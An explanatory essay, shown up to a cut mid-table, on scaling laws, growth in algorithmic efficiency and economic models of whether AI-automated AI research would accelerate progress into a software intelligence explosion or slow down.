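# Diminishing returns to scaling and AI-run research: will AI progress speed up or slow down?

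## What scaling laws say, and what counts as linear progress

Scaling laws are empirical formulas that predict how well an AI model will perform from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. They have guided the development of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, since about 2020. According to these formulas, each further improvement requires a growing multiple of computing power. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, and AI systems do a growing share of that research. Whether AI progress speeds up, holds steady or slows depends on how these trends combine and on what one means by a steady pace, since the same series of models can appear to stall on one measure and improve explosively on another.

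### The power law

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss (or log-perplexity) is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 14%. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because human writing is not fully predictable.

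In its simplest form the scaling law is

L = L∞ + K × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the training run, L∞ is the floor, K is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast returns diminish. The part above the floor, L − L∞, is the reducible loss. On logarithmic axes it falls in a straight line as compute grows.

If α = 0.15, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which removes about 29% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left, or about 21% of the original amount. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 100.

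Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established the pattern for language models. They found power laws in model size, data and compute, with an exponent of 0.050 for compute. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor and two shrinking terms:

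L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their estimates were E = 1.69, p = 0.34 and q = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget, a bigger model means less training text. At the best split, shifting a little of the budget either way doesn't lower the loss, which keeps the two shrinking terms in a fixed ratio. As compute C grows, both terms then fall as C^(−pq/(p+q)), so the compute exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, estimated p = 0.35 and q = 0.37 instead. Those values give a compute exponent of 0.18, so halving the reducible loss takes a little under 50 times the compute.

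Kaplan and colleagues got a lower exponent, 0.050, largely because they did not subtract the floor. The slope of the total loss equals α times the share of the loss that is reducible, so if a third of the loss is reducible, an exponent of 0.15 looks like 0.05. Exponents from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and newer fits do not settle on one number. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses one exponent for small runs and another for large ones. The large-run exponent was between 0.029 and 0.030 for every optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training).

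The formula has had some success in forecasting. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and correctly predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. Still, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes. One plausible cause of a change in slope is that training text mixes many domains. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) points out that the domains models learn quickly saturate early, after which the loss depends mainly on the slower ones. If so, an exponent fitted at modest compute budgets would predict too much improvement at large ones. The laboratories' own loss curves are better evidence on this question because they reach much larger scales than the public fits.

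### Effective compute

Better methods can change K and lower the whole curve, as the 2022 work did. GPT-3 and Gopher, two flagship models of the time, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 was best. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the mistake to Kaplan and colleagues, who had extrapolated from the early stages of training runs and so favoured models that were too large. Correcting it gave a lower loss for the same compute.

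*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model of fixed quality needs a tenth of the compute it needed at the starting date, A has risen from 1 to 10. In the paper's example, the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is A × C, where C is the compute actually used in training. It measures how much compute today's training run would have needed with the old methods, so doubling efficiency counts for as much as doubling the hardware.

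Compute is the easier of the two to track. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Companies achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips.

Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3x a year for pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text) and two for the whole process, 3.5x and 10x a year. The 10x estimate comes from Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x, and he warns that his guess might change for trivial reasons.

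Estimates of efficiency gains vary partly because researchers rarely see one laboratory's old methods tested at new scales. They must infer how much of each year's improvement came from compute and assign the rest to efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by comparing models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Their central estimate was a 6-fold efficiency gain per year, but it was 4-fold when they took the effect of compute from Meta's Llama 2 models and 20-fold when they took it from Llama 3.1. The estimate rises when compute appears to improve capability less, because more of the observed progress is then assigned to efficiency.

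The other reason is that people count different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives a low estimate. It argues that changes to the core learning algorithm have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer (the network design that nearly all language models share) and its proper tuning. The essay's test case is nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's performance for $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI paid. It splits that 600-fold saving roughly into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering optimisations and 8 for better data. Hardware does not belong in A under any definition, but whether to include data is a choice that makes a large difference to the estimate.

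At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach each of a series of capability levels. On a weighted average, that compute falls by a factor of about 60 a year, though the author's overall guess is nearer 20. This method fully counts gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. As Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes, distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't make a new one reachable, so the estimate is the wrong one for forecasting the frontier.

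Efficiency seems to grow by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, with data and later training stages accounting for most of the difference between the low and high ends. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this would mean that effective compute grows by a factor of 15 to 50 a year. However, part of the apparent efficiency growth may depend on growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations at small scale and could reproduce less than a factor of 10 of an estimated 22,000-fold gain.

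### Three yardsticks

Few people care about loss for its own sake. They care about what models can do, and two measures of that have become standard.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It uses a statistical model by Ho and colleagues that gives each AI model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Expected scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve, and the benchmark's steepness sets how sharply they rise. Fitting all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, put old and new models on one scale even when they had never been tested on the same benchmark. The published index rescales the capability numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets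 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.

The fit uses no data on compute or dates, yet capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (2.718), or about 15 points per tenfold increase.

The other measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with their capability scores, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their formula, a 15-point gain on the rescaled index corresponds to a time horizon about 10 times longer.

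The table follows one hypothetical series of models across three tenfold increases in effective compute, with α = 0.15.

| Effective compute | Reducible loss remaining | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | start | 1× |
| 10× | 71% | +15 | 10× |
| 100× | 50% | +30 | 100× |
| 1,000× | 35% | +45 | 1,000× |

When the columns are plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, the loss flattens, the ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon grows exponentially. Someone who wanted to show that scaling has hit diminishing returns would plot the loss, and someone who wanted to show an explosion would plot the time horizon, even though they agreed on the facts about the models. The shapes also depend on the horizontal axis. On a linear axis the ECI flattens too, because each 15-point gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before, while the time horizon in this example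 rises in proportion to compute.

The slope of 15 may overstate the effect of compute, because it comes from comparing models in general, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Results are mixed within families of models that share a recipe. Meta trained the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger took ten times the compute, and it is 15 points ahead on the scores that Epoch AI publishes. For Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters took about 50 times the compute and gained under 14 points, or 8 points per tenfold increase.

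Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If effective compute grows 15 to 50 times a year, a slope of 15 predicts a rise of 18 to 25 points a year, which is more than observed, while a slope of 8 predicts 9 to 14. So either extra compute raises capability less than the pooled estimate suggests, or effective compute has lately grown more slowly than the long-run rates imply. The second is quite possible. Anson Ho of Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

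### The problem of units

The ECI's straight line isn't necessarily a truer picture of progress than the other two curves, because nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 is the same amount of improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a given capability score means. They can harmlessly multiply all the capability scores by a constant or shift them, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The choice of an S-shaped curve matters more, because it determines how many points separate a benchmark score of 50% from one of 90%. A curve of another shape could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, which would keep the models in the same order but might bend the straight line.

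The frontier on the index rose 6 points a year before reasoning models, and has risen more than twice as fast since. That may well be a real acceleration, but benchmark designers also started testing more mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. The method Ho and colleagues used also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

Loss and time horizon are both measured in real units, but equal changes in either may not be equal gains in ability. Most of what a language model predicts is easy, but the last small part of the reducible loss could include hard predictions, such as the next step of a proof. A small late reduction in loss may therefore matter more than a large early one. The time horizon doubles every few months, and each doubling adds more hours than all the previous ones combined. If hours measured ability directly,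 a new chatbot that doubled its predecessor's time horizon would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first neural networks to that predecessor, which few people believe.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the pace of progress by effective compute, which is measured in operations using the methods of a fixed date and so does not depend on how anyone scores a benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues note that their test for acceleration also does not depend on how capability is scaled. The test multiplies their figure of 6.5, which does depend on the scale, by the response of research effort to capability. Rescaling capability changes these two numbers in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. However, researchers still dispute what counts as efficiency when calculating effective compute, and it does not measure how useful or dangerous a model is.

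Linear progress here means a constant yearly gain in the logarithm of effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold every year, progress is linear, although most people would call that growth exponential. Progress is superlinear if the yearly growth factor rises, for example from 15 to 25 to 40, and sublinear if it falls, for example from 15 to 10 to 6, even though effective compute still grows several-fold each year.

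A power law does not by itself slow progress under this definition. With α = 0.15, 15-fold annual growth removes a third of the remaining reducible loss each year for as long as it lasts. The diminishing returns appear as rising training costs, which Epoch AI reports are growing 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. A training run that grows fivefold a year takes an increasing share of that supply, which cannot continue indefinitely. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, efficiency growth would have to double from threefold to sixfold a year to keep progress linear.

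## How the two trends combine in one equation

Whether efficiency growth could double like that depends on how much research goes into it and on how quickly the remaining gains get harder to find. Economists have long studied the same problem in other industries, and most models of AI-run research use an equation from that work. The equation gives a simple test for whether progress would speed up, though the test depends on strong assumptions about what AI researchers would be like.

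### Jones's law of idea production

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a law for how research effort turns into better technology. Applied to AI, it reads

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort (human labour, AI labour and experimental compute combined into one quantity) and θ is a constant. The growth rate is proportional, (1/A) × dA/dt, so efficiency that triples every year has a constant growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

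The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. If β = 0.5 and efficiency has risen fourfold, the same research effort yields half the annual percentage gain it did at the start. AI research has already used up some of its easy, one-time gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

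The exponent λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress at that moment. If λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times the effort, because teams test the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

What matters most is the ratio r = λ/β. To see why, suppose that research effort never changes. If A starts at 1, the law then gives

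A = (1 + βθR^λ × t)^(1/β)

Efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. After a long time, the 1 inside the brackets becomes negligible, and A is proportional to R^(λ/β). A permanent doubling of research effort therefore eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which is 2.8 if r = 1.5 and 1.6 if r = 0.7.

Efficiency grows steadily only if research effort keeps growing. If research effort R grows at a constant rate, efficiency A eventually grows at r times that rate. With r = 1, research effort would have to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling.

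Other fields show the same need for growing effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. In their best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They concluded that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked, which in Jones's law means β is above zero.

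That doesn't mean r is low. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort. If chip density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times, which puts r at nearly 5, even though the average researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by more than 90%. At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. With a range this wide, we can't infer much about AI from the general finding that ideas get harder to find. Estimates have to come from software itself, and the central ones Tadepalli lists range from about 0.8 to 4.

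### AI researchers on fixed hardware

When AI does the research, better algorithms increase the number of researchers. If a company halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, it can run twice as many on the same chips. Epoch AI and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) both study the extreme case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Research effort (R) is then proportional to efficiency (A), so R = cA, where c depends on the amount of hardware.

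This step assumes that the efficiency of running models improves in line with A, which measures the efficiency of training them. Chan and colleagues warn that nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for running and training. Epoch AI adds that the step leaves out experiments, which may need a lot of computing power however good the software gets.

Now suppose that efficiency doubles. Having twice as many AI researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. The net effect is a factor of 2^(λ−β). Putting R = cA into Jones's law gives the same result for any change in A:

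growth rate of A = g × A^(λ−β)

where g is the growth rate at the start, when A = 1. There are three possible outcomes.

- If r is below 1, β is larger than λ and growth slows. Efficiency never stops rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- If r = 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and A becomes infinite on a particular date unless some limit intervenes.

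Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could take over all AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress would still slow down. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought that one would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines.

The equation has an exact solution when λ and β differ:

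A = [1 − (λ−β) × g × t]^(−1/(λ−β))

The following example illustrates the formula and is not a forecast. It assumes that λ = 1, so β = 1/r, and that efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. Training compute is constant, and the exponent α that links compute to loss is 0.15.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency after 1 year | 3.9× | 3× | 2.5× |
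| Efficiency after 2 years | 52× | 9× | 4.7× |
| Efficiency after 2.5 years | 1,660× | 16× | 6.1× |
| Reducible loss left after 1 year | 81% | 85% | 87% |
| Reducible loss left after 2 years | 55% | 72% | 79% |
| Reducible loss left after 2.5 years | 33% | 66% | 76% |

With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 6.8 months, the second 5.4 and the third 4.3. Each takes 79% as long as the one before, so even an infinite number of doublings would take about 2.7 years in total. With r = 0.7, the first three doublings take 8.8, 11.9 and 16 months. After ten years, efficiency would have risen 58-fold, compared with 59,000-fold if r = 1.

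The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. After a year, efficiency is only 1.6 times as high with r = 1.5 as with r = 0.7. Existing estimates of yearly efficiency growth differ by much more than that.

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large in the first column, r would still be 1.5, but efficiency would take 5.5 years to diverge instead of 2.7.

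Fixed hardware is also a restrictive assumption, because companies keep buying chips. Suppose that r = 0.7 and that the hardware running the AI researchers grows 2.5-fold a year, like current sales of AI computing power. Research effort then rises with both the hardware and its efficiency. The exponential growth rate of efficiency settles at r/(1−r) times that of the hardware, so efficiency grows about 8.5-fold a year, well above the initial tripling. If r is below 1, software alone therefore can't sustain an acceleration, but progress can still accelerate temporarily and then stay fast and linear for as long as the hardware keeps growing.

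### From efficiency to loss

In the example above, better algorithms are the only source of growth in effective compute, so the reducible loss falls as A^(−α). Because of this power law, the paths differ less in loss than in efficiency. After two years, efficiency is 11 times higher with r = 1.5 than with r = 0.7, yet 55% of the reducible loss remains with r = 1.5, compared with 79% with r = 0.7.

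The shape of the loss curve can also mislead, because the curve can flatten while efficiency growth speeds up. The loss falls at a rate equal to α times the growth rate of A times the remaining reducible loss, so the rate is proportional to A^(λ−β−α). For the curve to steepen, λ − β must be greater than α, not just greater than zero. With λ = 1 and α = 0.15, that requires an r above 1.18. If r were 1.1, efficiency growth would accelerate toward a vertical asymptote while the loss curve kept flattening. A flattening loss curve is therefore weak evidence against acceleration, while a steepening one is stronger evidence for it, provided that growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

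With r = 1.5, the loss reaches its floor after 2.7 years, when efficiency becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls cases like this coordinate singularities, a term from physics for infinities that come from the choice of measure. Another measure of the same system can stay finite. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes, which becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. Infinite effective compute would likewise mean only that a model predicted text as well as the scaling law allows. Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would make current kinds of AI good at tasks with no clean way to grade the results.

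### What stops the curve

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. The equation describes part of the path, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of a disease. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that frictions would typically slow hyperbolic growth (the kind that r > 1 produces) long before it reached the singularity, making the full curve S-shaped. Chan and colleagues note that physical limits on computation must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. They also caution that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates at issue here.

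Growth might slow much sooner if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose a training method has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. Some techniques also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Progress may therefore meet the test for self-sustaining acceleration only until the easier part of the work runs out, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

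Ord's main objection is that the differential equation lets every gain feed back into research immediately. In practice, someone (or some AI system) must design, train and deploy a better model before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains are. For that to happen, the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. In his model, AI systems work on making chips faster and run on those chips themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

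Training runs can take three months or more, so a minimum time between improvements is plausible. If r stays at 1.5 in the worked example but the AI researchers improve only once every three months, when a new model arrives, efficiency rises 17-fold in two years instead of 52-fold. After three years it has risen about 370-fold, whereas in the original equation it reaches infinity before then. Growth still speeds up, from about 3-fold in the first year to more than 20-fold in the third. Ord's argument is a good reason to reject the vertical asymptote, but it does little to rule out very fast improvement over a few years.

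Later growth depends on how much each generation adds. Ord thinks each one could plausibly improve on the last by a fixed proportion. Growth would then accelerate while AI shortened the generation time. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would continue at a fast but constant exponential rate, then level off as the technology neared its limits. If progress is defined by effective compute, progress on fixed hardware would be superlinear, then linear, then sublinear.

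### More AI researchers or better ones

So far, better algorithms have only increased the number of AI researchers. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats the number of researchers as a substitute for their quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe. If it is false, a data centre full of mediocre AI researchers may achieve less than the equation predicts, and making them modestly better may help more than adding many more of them.

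Chan and colleagues consider better researchers separately. In this case, a developer with a fixed stock of compute uses every gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Under this assumption, R = cA holds again, so the threshold for acceleration is still r = 1.

A developer might get more researchers and better ones at the same time. As an illustration, let the number of researchers rise in proportion to A, as before, and let the output of each one rise as A^γ. Research effort is then proportional to A^(1+γ), and the growth rate of A varies as A^(λ(1+γ)−β). Growth speeds up if

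r > 1/(1+γ)

If quadrupling effective compute doubles what each researcher achieves, γ is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.67. Growth with r = 0.7, which slowed down in the table, would now speed up slightly. The calculation is generous because developers often have to choose between more AI researchers and better ones. A larger model may do better research, but it takes more computing power to run, so the same chips can run fewer copies.

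The result is different if quality rises only with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose each researcher's output is 1 + k × ln A. A 1% rise in A then raises output by k/(1 + k × ln A) per cent, which shrinks towards zero as A grows. With k = 0.5, the threshold for r starts at 0.67, as in the previous case. It rises to 0.81 after a tenfold increase in efficiency and 0.90 after a thousandfold increase, and keeps approaching 1.

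The extra push can have a large effect before it dies away. If r = 0.9 and λ = 1, growth keeps accelerating until efficiency has risen about 1,100-fold, by which time efficiency is growing nearly 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. If r = 0.7, growth stops accelerating once efficiency has risen by 40%. If r is exactly 1, the equation becomes one that Ord discusses at length, in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. Efficiency then grows doubly exponentially, which is faster than any exponential, but never becomes infinite.

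It isn't clear which of these cases is closer to the truth. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. On the ECI, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about the same number of points. Research output rises with the logarithm of effective compute if every point adds a fixed amount to a researcher's output, but as a power of effective compute if every point raises that output by a fixed percentage. ECI scores alone can't settle which is true, because nobody knows how much each point changes research output. To find out, someone would have to measure the research that successive models produce.

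### What a small α changes

A small α weakens the loop, but it affects only part of it. If α is only 0.15, even a huge gain in efficiency lowers the loss only a little, so AI researchers hardly improve. But the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run depends on how much computing power each one needs, not on α. If r is above 1, the growing number of researchers is enough for acceleration under the model's assumptions, even if their quality never changes.

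The exponent α matters for the quality of AI researchers. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a researcher's output is proportional to (reducible loss)^(−κ). Since the reducible loss varies as A^(−α), output varies as A^(ακ), so γ = α × κ. If halving the reducible loss doubles a researcher's output, κ is 1. The threshold for r is then 0.87 with α = 0.15 and 0.95 with α = 0.05, so better researchers help only slightly. If halving the reducible loss instead makes a researcher 16 times as productive, κ is 4 and the thresholds are 0.63 and 0.83. The scaling law doesn't determine κ. A value of 4 is less extravagant than it may sound, because with α = 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the effective compute, and the gap between two models that far apart is large.

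A small α also has an effect in the opposite direction, because a good idea is worth more compute, and raises A more, when it is harder to lower the loss by adding compute. Suppose a new training method removes 5% of the reducible loss at any given level of compute. A developer without the method would need 1.4 times the compute to match it if α = 0.15, and 2.8 times if α = 0.05.

### When number and quality cannot replace each other

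In the calculations above, number and quality multiply, so a large enough gain in one can make up for slow gains in the other. Tadepalli builds a model in which that is impossible. AI research consists of many interdependent tasks, only some of which AI can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency, so quality and quantity remain interchangeable within a task. Tadepalli finds that easier to accept than treating them as interchangeable across research as a whole.

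If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply while people remain the bottleneck on the others. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

human research labour × (share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks. If σ = 0, so that no substitution is possible, unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most 10 times what the human researchers could produce alone. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times. How much the last 10% of tasks holds research back therefore depends heavily on a number that economists have mostly estimated from other parts of the economy.

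If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the amount of AI labour stays the same. The company spreads a fixed amount of computing power over more tasks, and progress eventually slows because ideas get harder to find.

In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if two returns are both above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the AI labour that the hardware supplies and the ceiling set by the human-only tasks. If efficiency improves too slowly, no rate of improvement in capability can compensate, whereas in the earlier calculation a large γ could make up for a low r.

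Research can keep accelerating without full automation, however, if the share of work that needs people shrinks fast enough and the supply of AI labour keeps up. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length, its time horizon, and none of the longer ones, and that the amount of work declines in a regular way as tasks get longer. Under the central estimate of this decline, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, so the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

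## The case that AI-run research outpaces diminishing returns

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good predicted that machines would speed up their own improvement. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people could. His argument predates the equations now used to study the question, and he did not estimate how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build. Researchers who share his conclusion have since tried to make those estimates.

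In 2023, Tom Davidson modelled the automation of AI research for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In what he called a compute-centric framework, AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. He split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. According to a summary on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

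The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that Davidson's model, with his settings, originally put human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson never claimed that the model described the period after full automation well, and his later work concentrates on that period.

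### A much larger workforce

Daniel Eth and Davidson set out the modern argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine AI that can do every part of AI research and assume that hardware stays constant from the day this AI arrives.

Many copies of such a system could work at once, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. By their estimate, the chips that train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software, but very few of them work on the most capable models.

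Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2026 by counting tokens. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and AI models used about 500,000 on research tasks that allowed them up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

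These numbers depend on an expert-level AI researcher costing about as much to run as today's models, and it might cost far more. Eth and Davidson concede that the first such systems could need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But Chan and colleagues calculate that efficiency gains, even at their current pace, would lower the cost enough to expand an automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

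Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that with so much extra labour, the efficiency of AI software might double every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote.

The easy discoveries would then run out faster too, so progress might soon slow again. Eth and Davidson expect the feedback to be the stronger effect, because the efficiency of AI software has tended to double more often than the number of people working on it. Allowing for gains that the efficiency data miss, they put r between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because these AI researchers would not have the growing computing power for experiments that past researchers had. That range spans the threshold, and they conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely".

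Even if r is below 1, progress could be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Long training runs could limit how much AI-run research speeds up progress. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency improves 30-fold, for example, a developer could cut a two-month training run to a third of its length and still use ten times the effective compute. They suggest that training time could eventually approach zero, which Ord's minimum generation time would rule out. Even if training time can't fall that far, their argument still supports a large but limited speed-up.

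They also describe how efficiency could keep growing exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. That requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But people might bring it about by restricting AI research whenever it seemed too fast and relaxing the rules whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened COVID restrictions.

### Simulating the explosion

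Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) tries to estimate the size of the speed-up. In its scenario, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems. Each is as capable as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. Hardware again stays constant.

The simulation doubles the quality of the software over and over and adds up the time. Each doubling time follows from the one before:

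next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r counts only the returns to labour, because the computing power for experiments does not grow. The penalty for working in parallel is p, so doubling the number of AI researchers overnight would multiply the pace of progress by 2^p. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to labour and half to experiments, and they set λ, which measures duplicated work, at 0.6. Their value of p is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster.

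They drew the four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research labour (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-work exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

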